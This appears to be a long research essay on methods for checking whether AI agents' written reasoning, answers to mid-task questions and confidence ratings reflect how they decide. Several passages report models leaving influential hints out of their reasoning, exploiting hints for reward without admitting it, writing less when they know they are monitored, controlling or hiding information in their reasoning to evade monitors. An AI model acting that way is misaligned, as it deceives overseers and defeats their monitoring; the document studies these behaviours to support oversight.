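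To test whether thinking aloud is harmless in people, researchers usually compare a talking group with a silent one and hope to find no difference. This test doesn't work the same way for a model, because removing the written reasoning also removes the place where the model keeps intermediate results, so it should do worse on hard problems. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, the writing is highly reactive, meaning that producing it changes the performance being studied. This partly helps investigators, because a step that the model has to read before it can continue is better evidence of how it reached its answer than a remark it could have left out.

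Ericsson and Simon's requirement that people voice only what is already in short-term memory has no clear equivalent in a model, which holds information in its activations as well as in its text and doesn't have to write down what the activations contain. Text can even help a model without describing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) includes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the problems raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from 77%, although the numbers contained no information about the problems. They presumably gave the model more positions at which to calculate.

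People thinking aloud are also not supposed to explain themselves to a listener, but a model learned to write largely from text that people wrote for readers. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, remarks that students had made while solving chemistry problems and asked it to continue as a novice would. The students often spoke in fragments. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a tidy solution in several steps. When the model had more information about the problem, its text followed even more smoothly from what came before, and so resembled the students' speech even less.

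That experiment tested imitation, and the reasoning a model writes for its own use may be much messier. Still, psychologists learn a lot from hesitations and false starts in a human transcript. Smooth text from a model doesn't show that the task was easy for it or that it considered only one approach.

Reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train models, can shape the text further. It makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a well-scored answer, so a way of writing that leads to good answers becomes more common whether or not it describes how the model reached them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning.

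Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this and related abilities for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The article also describes a clear case of reactivity in OpenAI's own tests, where agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

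### Planted hints

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Then they count how often the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. Maier planted a hint for people in much the same way when he brushed past the cord.

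Turpin and colleagues established this design in 2023. Besides the example questions described earlier, whose correct answer always came first, they used prompts in which an authority figure suggested an answer. The models followed this cue too, again without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that had learned to reason at length before answering. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they used six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

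A model may be more likely to mention a harmful hint than a helpful one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to argue against it, whereas it can just use a helpful one.

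Young extended the test to 12 openly available models and 498 exam questions from two standard sets. The hints included the opinion of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, and an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint suggested. By Young's main scoring method, the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

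A switch to the hinted answer does not prove that the hint caused the change. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A model might change a low-confidence answer when anything is added to the question. If it then picked at random among the other three options, it would choose the hinted one a third of the time, and its reasoning would be accurate without crediting the hint. Repeated runs and a control that adds an irrelevant sentence would show how common such cases are.

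### Mentioning a hint or admitting its influence

Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. The first method searched the reasoning for phrases such as a professor having "said" or "believed" something, and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. If there was no match, three language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method asked Claude Sonnet 4 alone that question in every case. The first method gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%, and the second gave 69.7%.

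| Hint | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's formatting | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint when measured by phrase search and panel, but second least often when judged by Claude. This could be because a model might note that the professor favours B, say it will check independently, and then reach B by another argument. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence may not, because the model never says that the professor influenced its answer. The choice of method also changes which models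 look trustworthy. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh by Claude's judgement, at 68.3%.

The scoring method therefore raises its own problem of construct validity. "Acknowledging a hint" can mean mentioning it or admitting to having relied on it, and a score is hard to interpret until the researcher chooses a meaning. A mention may be enough for a monitor that only flags suspicious cues, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent made a decision needs the admission. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human coding, so there is no independent standard for deciding which is more accurate.

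Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Young reports an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, as judged by Claude, nearly twice the 39% reported by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that Claude applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. With all three differences present, it is hard to tell from the gap whether the model became more candid.

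The findings also depend on which text the researcher reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the models were asked to pick one option, and a short answer may contain no reasons. Either way, an investigator who had only the final answers would miss most of the evidence.

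### Problems solved without written steps

A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, because doing so takes no working out. There is more reason to trust written reasoning when a model cannot do the task without it. If a plan has more steps than the model can manage internally, some of them must appear in the text, where a reader may spot them. The text doesn't have to be a perfect record for this to work. Young credits Baker and colleagues with distinguishing reasoning that exactly mirrors the model's internal calculation from reasoning that is only informative enough to catch harmful behaviour.

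Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 tests of how much a monitor can infer about a model's behaviour. Monitoring improved as the models reasoned for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could be as capable as a larger one and easier to monitor, though it used more compute in total. It also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models of the time.

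How far this argument applies depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that has changed quickly. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. These times measure problem difficulty, not how long the models took. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes, also for mathematics alone.

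The limit is harder to establish for other kinds of task. The researchers who cite AISI's figure also used 37 sets of problems to make a broader estimate of Astra's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard problems to locate the limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This gave a horizon of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and they thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes.

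One commenter objected that the upper limit comes from the imaginary failures, and that Astra might well complete about half of real tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours. The objection seems right about the upper limit, but it doesn't affect the large improvement over GPT-5.5. Astra's ability was also very uneven. Its horizon on KenKen, a number puzzle, was under a minute, so a single average could mislead an investigator about any particular task.

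Many decisions take a person less than half an hour. A buyer might need ten minutes to choose between Marsh and Harlow, the two suppliers in the earlier example, and a model like Astra may be able to make that choice without writing any steps. Its written reasoning could still be accurate, but the task would not be hard enough to guarantee that. An investigator can check whether the agent needs written reasoning by having it make the same decision in many branches without any. If it chooses as well and as consistently as before, it did not need the text.

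OpenAI's own documentation for Astra also reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack, a technology news site. In its November study, OpenAI predicts further decline as models become more intelligent, but it measured only two imperfect proxies: how well models do without written reasoning, and how well they control what they write.

### Coding the steps and editing them

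Psychologists code think-aloud transcripts against outside criteria rather than simply accepting them as records of thought. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) applies the same principle to models, treating their written reasoning as a claim to check. Its practical aim is to build a Q-matrix, a table showing which skills each question on a test requires.

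One of their questions is 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. The solver must separate the whole numbers from the fractions, borrow one whole because 7/12 is larger than 4/12, subtract to get 1 9/12, and simplify to 1 3/4. The model solves the problem and labels each step with the skill it uses. It may apply a label only to a step that performs the operation, not to one that just mentions it. The researchers then collect the labels for each question, compare them with an expert list of required skills, and return to the individual steps where the two disagree.

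When the researchers designed problems to require known skills, four models labelled the required skills and left out the others. On 11 established test questions, the average overlap with the experts' table of required skills was 0.809, where 1 is complete agreement. Models that filled in the table directly, without solving the problems, averaged 0.877 and varied less between attempts. The written steps therefore didn't improve the table, but they let the researchers trace disagreements to particular causes, such as the labelling rules or the way a model had divided its work into steps.

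This method has two weaknesses that need fixing before it can probe how an agent decides. The model labels the steps in its own solution, and someone else should do this instead. The criteria describe what the problem requires, so a good match shows that the text contains the right operations, but the model may have reached its answer in another way.

Independent coding used to be too slow for large studies. Two members of Wurgaft's team took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable ones in under two hours for $74. All seven models the team tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, so people still need to check a sample. When Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared ways of making predictions from written reasoning, methods such as weighted word counts and activation probes (small classifiers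 that use a model's internal numbers) did better on average than language models reading the text. The comparison covered only seven tasks, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

An investigator has to change a reasoning step to find out whether it affected the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their written reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and rewording it. The models' answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

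With the purchasing agent, the investigator would save a branch after the agent has written its reasoning but before it has chosen a supplier. Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "Harlow delivered late on six of its last ten orders." She would continue many copies of the branch with the sentence intact, many with "on time" in place of "late", and many with neutral text of the same length in place of the sentence. She would use neutral text because simply deleting the sentence would remove room to calculate as well as content, as the counting experiment suggests. If the agent chooses Harlow more often after reading "on time", the sentence was influencing its choice.

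If the choices stay the same, the sentence may not have influenced them, or the agent may have reread the delivery record, which is still in its context, or noticed the contradiction and corrected it. The investigator can edit the record to match the sentence to help separate these possibilities. She can also make the agent answer immediately in some branches and let it continue writing in others, where a correction might be visible.

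Rewording an agent's reasoning tests whether the wording carries hidden information. Young notes that Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can hide information in the wording of their reasoning, where a human reader would not find it. If a paraphrase with the same plain meaning changes the agent's choices well beyond the usual variation between branches, the original wording was affecting those choices in a way that a reader could not see.

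All of these tests require access to the full reasoning and a way to continue the run from an edited version. Some commercial services provide only a summary of the reasoning, and editing a summary does not affect the text the agent used.

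## Questions that interrupt a task

Written reasoning contains only what the model happened to write down. An investigator who interrupts the task with a question can choose the subject and the moment. If she asks about the task environment, she can also check the answer.

Most research on such questions concerns situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, divides it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot might read the fuel gauge, realise she has too little fuel for the distance left, and foresee that she will have to divert.

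Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three levels. The experimenter freezes a simulator at a moment the pilot cannot predict, blanks the displays, asks questions and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), people managed several simulated systems at once, including a set of tanks and pumps. After each trial they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn at random from a bank of 91. A level 1 question might ask whether a certain pump was on, and a level 3 question whether a tank would be below its lower limit within 30 seconds. Guessing every answer would get about nine right, so only scores well above nine show awareness.

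The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays on. An air traffic controller can put off a question until she is ready and look up the answer on her screen. The experimenter records whether she is right and how long she takes. A controller who knows where to look will answer quickly even if she hasn't memorized every altitude.

Researchers who study mind-wandering also interrupt people, typically during a dull task such as reading a long text, and ask whether they were thinking about the task just before the interruption. Experimenters can't check the answers to these thought probes, whereas they can check an answer about whether a pump was on.

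### SAGAT and SPAM compared

In 2021, Endsley published a meta-analysis comparing the two techniques. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, gives her main results.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Displays during the question | Blank | Visible |
| What the experimenter scores | Accuracy | Accuracy and speed |
| Studies that detected the expected difference | 85.5% | 64% |
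| Studies in which the questions worsened performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The "expected difference" is one that theory predicts, such as experts having better awareness than novices. SAGAT's figure comes from 152 studies, and rises to 94% for the 64 that used it as Endsley intended. The percentages measure how often a technique found the expected difference, which is not the same as how often it was right. If a new cockpit display didn't improve awareness, a technique that found no improvement was right but still counts as a miss. The two techniques were also mostly tested in different studies, and Endsley invented SAGAT.

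The finding on intrusion is more surprising, because freezing a task seems more disruptive than asking a question alongside it. One explanation is that a pilot has nothing else to do while the task is frozen, but a controller answering a SPAM question still has aircraft to direct. However, some reviews call SAGAT intrusive, and one construction study found SPAM less intrusive. The reviews disagree partly because some use "intrusive" to mean affecting performance, and others use it for any disruption of the work. SAGAT also can't be used during real flights, because they can't be frozen.

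Critics also suspect that SAGAT tests memory. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* that a pilot who fails to recall an unremarkable detail doesn't necessarily have poor awareness. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. That counts against the idea that SAGAT merely rewards good memory, but a pilot facing a blank screen must still answer from memory. SPAM avoids this problem, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, a question asked during the task may direct people to information they would otherwise have missed.

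### An agent's display stays on

An experimenter can hide a pilot's displays and test the pilot's memory because the two are separate. An agent's context serves as both. If the experimenter leaves the context in place, the agent can look up the answer, as it could with the airline's baggage rule. If she deletes the relevant text, she also deletes the agent's record of the event, so a wrong answer shows only that the information was removed.

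Questioning an agent is therefore closer to SPAM than to SAGAT, but it loses SPAM's useful measure, response time, because the time a model takes to answer depends largely on how much text it writes. Questions about the second and third levels can also prompt an agent to work out something it had not considered, such as whether a tank would run dry.

When the agent can still read the text, a wrong answer is more informative than a right one, because the agent has failed to use information available to it. The error may also come from misunderstanding the question or struggling with the answer format, so the investigator should ask in more than one way.

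Thought probes transfer even less well. An agent asked what it was "thinking about" before the interruption can produce a plausible reply from the transcript, and no simulator records the right answer to check it against. To test the reply, the investigator would need to plant something in the model's activations and see whether the report changes, as Lindsey did.

### Questioning a copy

Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to a new server. A log in its context shows 40 GB of free disk space, and the backup needs 60 GB. The agent can run the backup now (option A) or clear old files first (option B).

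The investigator saves the agent's state just before this choice and makes several branches from it while the original run continues. In one she asks how much space is free, in another whether that is enough for the backup, and in a third what will happen if the backup starts now. She then gives an outside reader the same context and questions.

The reader will probably get these right, and if the agent does too, its answers are not evidence of privileged access. As with the purchasing agent's delivery record, the investigator tests whether the disk space affects the agent's choice by changing 40 GB to 400 GB wherever it appears and rerunning the decision without the questions.

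In people, too, good awareness does not always lead to good performance. A 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) cites a SAGAT study in which pilots had better awareness in a new fighter aircraft, but their missions still went less well than they should have, partly because the pilots had not adapted their tactics.

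The outside reader is most useful when the agent gets something wrong. Suppose the agent answers that there is enough room, the reader answers that there isn't, and the agent then runs the backup. The agent's answer predicted a mistake that no one would have expected from the transcript alone. A fair comparison uses another copy of the same model as the reader and has it read the transcript as someone else's, because a stronger model might do better just by reading logs more carefully.

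The investigator should decide in advance which questions to ask and at which steps, for example by drawing them at random as in SAGAT. Asking at only one step may not be enough. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that an agent may commit to a plan gradually over several steps, which makes its beliefs harder to track than in a single exchange. Asking the same question in fresh branches at successive steps would show roughly when the answer changed.

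The questions also have to go to the whole agent rather than to the model alone. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a bare model answering a questionnaire differs from an agent whose surrounding software builds its prompts and whose state depends on everything that has happened so far. The same model asked about disk space in an empty chat might give sensible answers that have little to do with what the agent does at step 40 of a task.

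### When no clean copy exists

A branch needs a copy of the environment as well as of the context. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) copies the environment in a household text game by replaying the episode from the start for each possible action, then restoring the state. This works if the game responds the same way to the same moves. Replaying a run on a live shopping site could place the order again, and the prices might have changed. The investigator can still question a copy of the agent if the copy doesn't act, but she needs a simulated site to test how an altered fact changes later events.

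The software around the model, called the "harness", is also part of the agent's state. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the task, model, starting record and random seed the same and varies only the harness. It then compares what the agents report about the state of the task, the cause of any failure, the constraints, their forecasts and the best next action. An investigator who moves a saved conversation into her own software may be questioning an agent in a different state from the original.

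When a commercial service shows only a summary of an agent's reasoning, a copy of the agent built from the visible text lacks some of that reasoning. The copy may then answer differently from the original, and the investigator can't tell why.

Other agents have to be copied too. If the database agent is negotiating a maintenance window with three other agents, a branch that messages them disturbs the original run. Someone who controls all four can save and restore them together. If one belongs to another company, she can only simulate it, and the branch then tests how the database agent behaves with the simulation.

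A question that has to be asked during the run can be disguised as part of the task. In some human studies, a confederate asks it within the scenario. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) does something similar with agents in a simulated world. A judge character creates a situation that calls for a response, such as by announcing that "Minjun is about to grab the lighter". The system is instructed to prefer such live alerts to hypothetical questions and to reject probes that give away the desired answer. The agent's response shows whether it acted on the information. If it did nothing, researchers can't tell from the response alone whether it failed to notice the danger, failed to understand it, or understood it but still didn't act.

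### Did the question change the choice?

A question left in the run can influence what the model does next. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in repeated two-player games, a model was less likely to choose its best option when that option was labelled "B" rather than "A", even when its internal beliefs clearly favoured it. The bias shrank when the researchers wrote those beliefs into the prompt, so putting the same beliefs into words changed the model's choices.

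People's decisions can also shift when they are paid for accurate predictions, as *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses. A player who earns money for predicting her opponent's reply has a reason to choose the move whose reply is easiest to predict. Some experimenters avoid this by asking players to predict the reply to every possible move.

Branches let an investigator measure such an effect. In the database example, she might ask one set of branches, "Is there enough room for the backup?", keep the answer in the context and let the agent choose. Another set continues without the question. Suppose 31 of 50 branches run the backup immediately after the question, and 38 of 50 do so without it. The rates are 62% and 76%, so the question seems to have reduced the rate by 14 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

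1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 points. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of 32 points to a rise of 4, so she can't conclude that the question changed the choice. She can't conclude that it was harmless either, which would be the more tempting mistake.

With 500 branches in each group and the same rates, the difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so a drop of 14 points would be clear evidence of reactivity. If the difference were 1 point, the true change could still be as large as 7 points, and she would have to decide whether that would be acceptable for her purpose. About 170 branches per group would give her an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 76% to 62%.

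To help explain any effect, a third group of branches would get an irrelevant question of similar length, such as which time zone the server uses. If the irrelevant question also reduces the rate, the interruption itself has an effect. If only the question about disk space reduces it, the probe has probably drawn the agent's attention to the disk, as Nguyen and colleagues feared would happen with people.

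### Benchmarks with a similar name

AI benchmarks of "situational awareness" mostly measure something different from what these methods measure. In AI safety research, the term usually means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as what kind of system it is and whether it is talking to a user or taking a test. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes the main benchmark of this kind, SAD, which has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions. The survey discusses SA-Bench under the same heading, though SA-Bench follows Endsley's three levels.

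*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines situational awareness in Endsley's sense, as an accurate picture of the external environment and how it will change, and treats self-awareness separately. Anyone comparing results therefore has to check the questions as well as the name of the ability being tested, because an agent may know which company trained it and still not notice that the disk is full.

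### Trials on agents in the middle of a task

Few studies have questioned agents partway through a task, and most of those use games or simulated rooms. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a SAGAT question with a known answer. Its agents did household tasks in a text-only simulation. An agent might read that there was a knife on the countertop and then go off to look for one. The researchers collected 100 such cases and added a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact to the agent's history.

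They did not rely on the word the model would have written. They compared the raw scores it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and corrected for any general preference by asking the same question without the history:

belief = (yes score − no score, with history) − (yes score − no score, without history)

Suppose a model scores "yes" 1.5 higher than "no" without the history and 1.0 higher with it. The corrected belief is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The history has moved the model towards "no", although it would still answer "yes".

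Wang's team asked the agents about a fact at three points. Before the action, the agents had little opinion on it. After the action but before its result, they had a strong and wrong belief. After they read the result, the belief moved slightly toward the truth but stayed wrong. Clutter in the context does not explain most of this, because 95% of the cases still showed the problem when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns.

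When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded much more often. This supports a link between belief and action, though the description may have told the agents more than the one fact they had overlooked. Changing only that fact would be a cleaner test. The probe also agreed with the agent's next written thought in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". This shows that the probe can predict what the agent will write, but not what drives its choice. Because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had already ignored the evidence, the results describe what these failures look like, not how often they happen.

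*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects, through either text descriptions or images, and write out a map of everything seen so far at each step. With text, the final maps scored 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 81.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With images, the scores fell to 32.2% and 52.1%. The step-by-step maps showed why, which the final answers could not. The models often recorded an object correctly and later overwrote it with an error.

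The researchers then moved or turned four objects and let the models explore again. GPT-5.2 kept the old facing direction in 68.9% of its answers about turned objects with images and 5.5% with text. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about current agents, but the method would work on any model.

Better maps were associated with better performance on later spatial questions. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.65, so map quality accounted for about 17% to 42% of the variation in performance. When the models had to write out a map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal picture is better than the map it can write down. Alternatively, the models may have relied on the flawed maps they wrote, which would be reactivity. In either case, an error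 in a long written answer doesn't prove that the agent lacked the information.

Neither team put its questions to an outside reader, so these studies can't show whether the agents' answers contained more than their histories did.

In games with hidden roles, agents' actions differ widely from their stated beliefs. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compares each agent's vote with a running record of which player is most likely to be a werewolf, and finds that the two often differ. The paper treats a mismatch as meaningful only when the record points clearly to one suspect, which is a sensible rule for any probe that compares beliefs with choices.

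*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a stricter test. The researchers ask a model for its belief in one context and for an action in another, using the same information. If the stated belief includes everything the model knows that is relevant to the decision, its action should provide no further evidence about the truth. For example, if an agent reports a 60% chance of failure for each server in a group, but restarts 80% of those that had failed and only 40% of those that hadn't, it was using information that its reports left out.

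The test assumes that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs, and passing it proves little. An agent that reported random probabilities and acted at random would pass, because neither its reports nor its actions would depend on the server.

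## Confidence ratings

Investigators can ask an agent to rate its confidence in a decision, such as "80% sure", because its answers about its reasons or its surroundings don't show how sure it is. These ratings help them see whether the agent can tell its well-founded answers from its guesses. Psychologists count this ability as part of metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) include metacognition among ten faculties that an AGI would need and note that good tests of it are scarce.

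### Calibration and sensitivity

Ratings are calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They are sensitive if confidence is higher when the answer is right. Ratings can have either property without the other.

Suppose two agents each sort 50 forged and 50 genuine invoices. Both flag 40 of the forged ones and wrongly flag 10 of the genuine ones, so each gets 80 out of 100 right. Agent A gives every answer 80% confidence. Agent B gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 70% to the other 50, 35 of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Agent B's ratings are more useful to an auditor who has time to recheck only 50 invoices. She would find 15 of Agent B's 20 mistakes by rechecking its 70% answers. With Agent A, she would have to pick at random and would find about 10.

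The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities, barely separates the two agents:

Brier score = average of (f − c)²

Here f is the confidence, written as a probability, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a standard way to split it into parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, so it depends only on performance. C is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of answers at that level that were right. R, called resolution, is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. Both agents have an O of 0.16 and a C of zero. Agent B's only advantage is an R of 0.01.

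Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, offers a measure that concentrates on sensitivity. It starts with performance on the task itself:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of forged invoices that the agent flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine ones it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For both agents, d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.2), or 1.68.

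Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, where an ideal judge uses all the evidence behind an answer to rate it. Researchers find it by fitting a model to the ratings, then divide it by d′:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
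| Meta-d′ | 0 | 1.32 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 0.79 |

Agent B's figures are based on the assumption that its mistakes and ratings are spread evenly over "forged" and "genuine" answers. An efficiency of 0.79 means that the agent lost about a fifth of the evidence available for the decision when it rated its confidence.

### Ratings, wagers and declining

Besides asking people for a rating, researchers can ask them to bet on their answers or let them decline a question. A bet gives people a reason to take the rating seriously, but it also reflects their attitude to risk. In a gambling task described in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people staked little when the odds were nearly even and more as the odds improved. A DeepSeek model staked about 90% at all odds, but it almost always chose the likelier outcome, so its flat stakes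 don't show that it failed to track the odds.

Declining to answer doesn't require language, so researchers also use it with animals. In one design, a rat smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right according to which is stronger. It can then wait for a delayed reward or leave and start a new trial. How often a subject declines depends on the penalty for a mistake as well as on its confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing, a subject maximises its expected score by answering only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 points.

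Fleming and Lau warn that two other influences can be mistaken for self-knowledge or a lack of it. The first is bias, a general tendency to give high or low ratings. A shy person might rate every answer low even though she can tell which are good, which distorts simple correlations between confidence and correctness. The second is difficulty, because the same person seems better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones on an easier task. Someone who performs at chance cannot tell them apart, since her right answers are lucky guesses. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ is meant to correct for difficulty, but later research has questioned whether it does so fully.

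These methods also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant from trial to trial, so that changes in confidence must come from the person. If difficulty varies, an outside reader could predict much of the person's confidence from which questions look hard. Most tests of language models use questions of very different difficulty, so the outside-reader control is especially important for confidence ratings.

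### Four measures of a model's confidence

| Measure | What the researcher records | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The rating the model writes when asked | Habitual phrases and round numbers |
| Answer probability | The probability the model gives to the fragments of its answer | Wording, length and earlier reasoning |
| Agreement | How often repeated attempts give the same answer | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
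| Declining | Whether the model passes when it is allowed to | Instructions, penalties and a habit of answering |

Agreement across samples, token probability and stated confidence can differ even for a single answer. A model with a firm misconception will repeat it in every sample, so agreement will be high. A model that knows a fact but could phrase it in five ways may give each phrasing a low probability. If the model reasons in writing before answering a multiple-choice question, the letter it gives may have a probability near 1 because the reasoning has already settled on it. The stated confidence is also generated text, which the model may produce in a separate step. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding from *Rescaling confidence* (2026) that over 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers.

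The confidence a model states is the closest measure to a human confidence rating, because the researcher asks the model the same question she would ask a person. But the model may not produce its reply through the same kind of process. The probability a model assigns to its answer has no human equivalent, since nobody can measure such a probability directly in a person.

Research on the subject goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They compared answer probabilities with how often the answers were right, and introduced two other measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives to an answer being correct when it is shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, which it is trained to predict from the question alone. Neither measure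 alone shows that the model has privileged access, since another model can make the same two judgements.

### Ratings and bets

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In one task, the models judged whether each of 20,000 sentences was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. As in the invoice example, they were almost equally good at the task, with d′ between 3.24 and 3.27, but their efficiencies differed, at 0.86 for GPT-5, 0.69 for DeepSeek and 0.90 for Mistral.

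The study also shows that differences in task difficulty can make comparisons of self-awareness misleading. On the sentiment task, a randomly chosen right answer from DeepSeek had an 80% chance of a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The figure was 67% for Mistral on a harder task, telling spoken sentences from written ones. DeepSeek looks more self-aware by this measure, but Mistral's efficiency was higher, at 0.77 against 0.69.

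Servajean and Servajean did not use an outside reader. Some sentences are obviously positive and others are ambiguous, and any competent reader could give the ambiguous ones lower confidence ratings. The efficiencies show that the models' ratings were informative, which is all the study set out to measure, but they are not evidence of privileged access.

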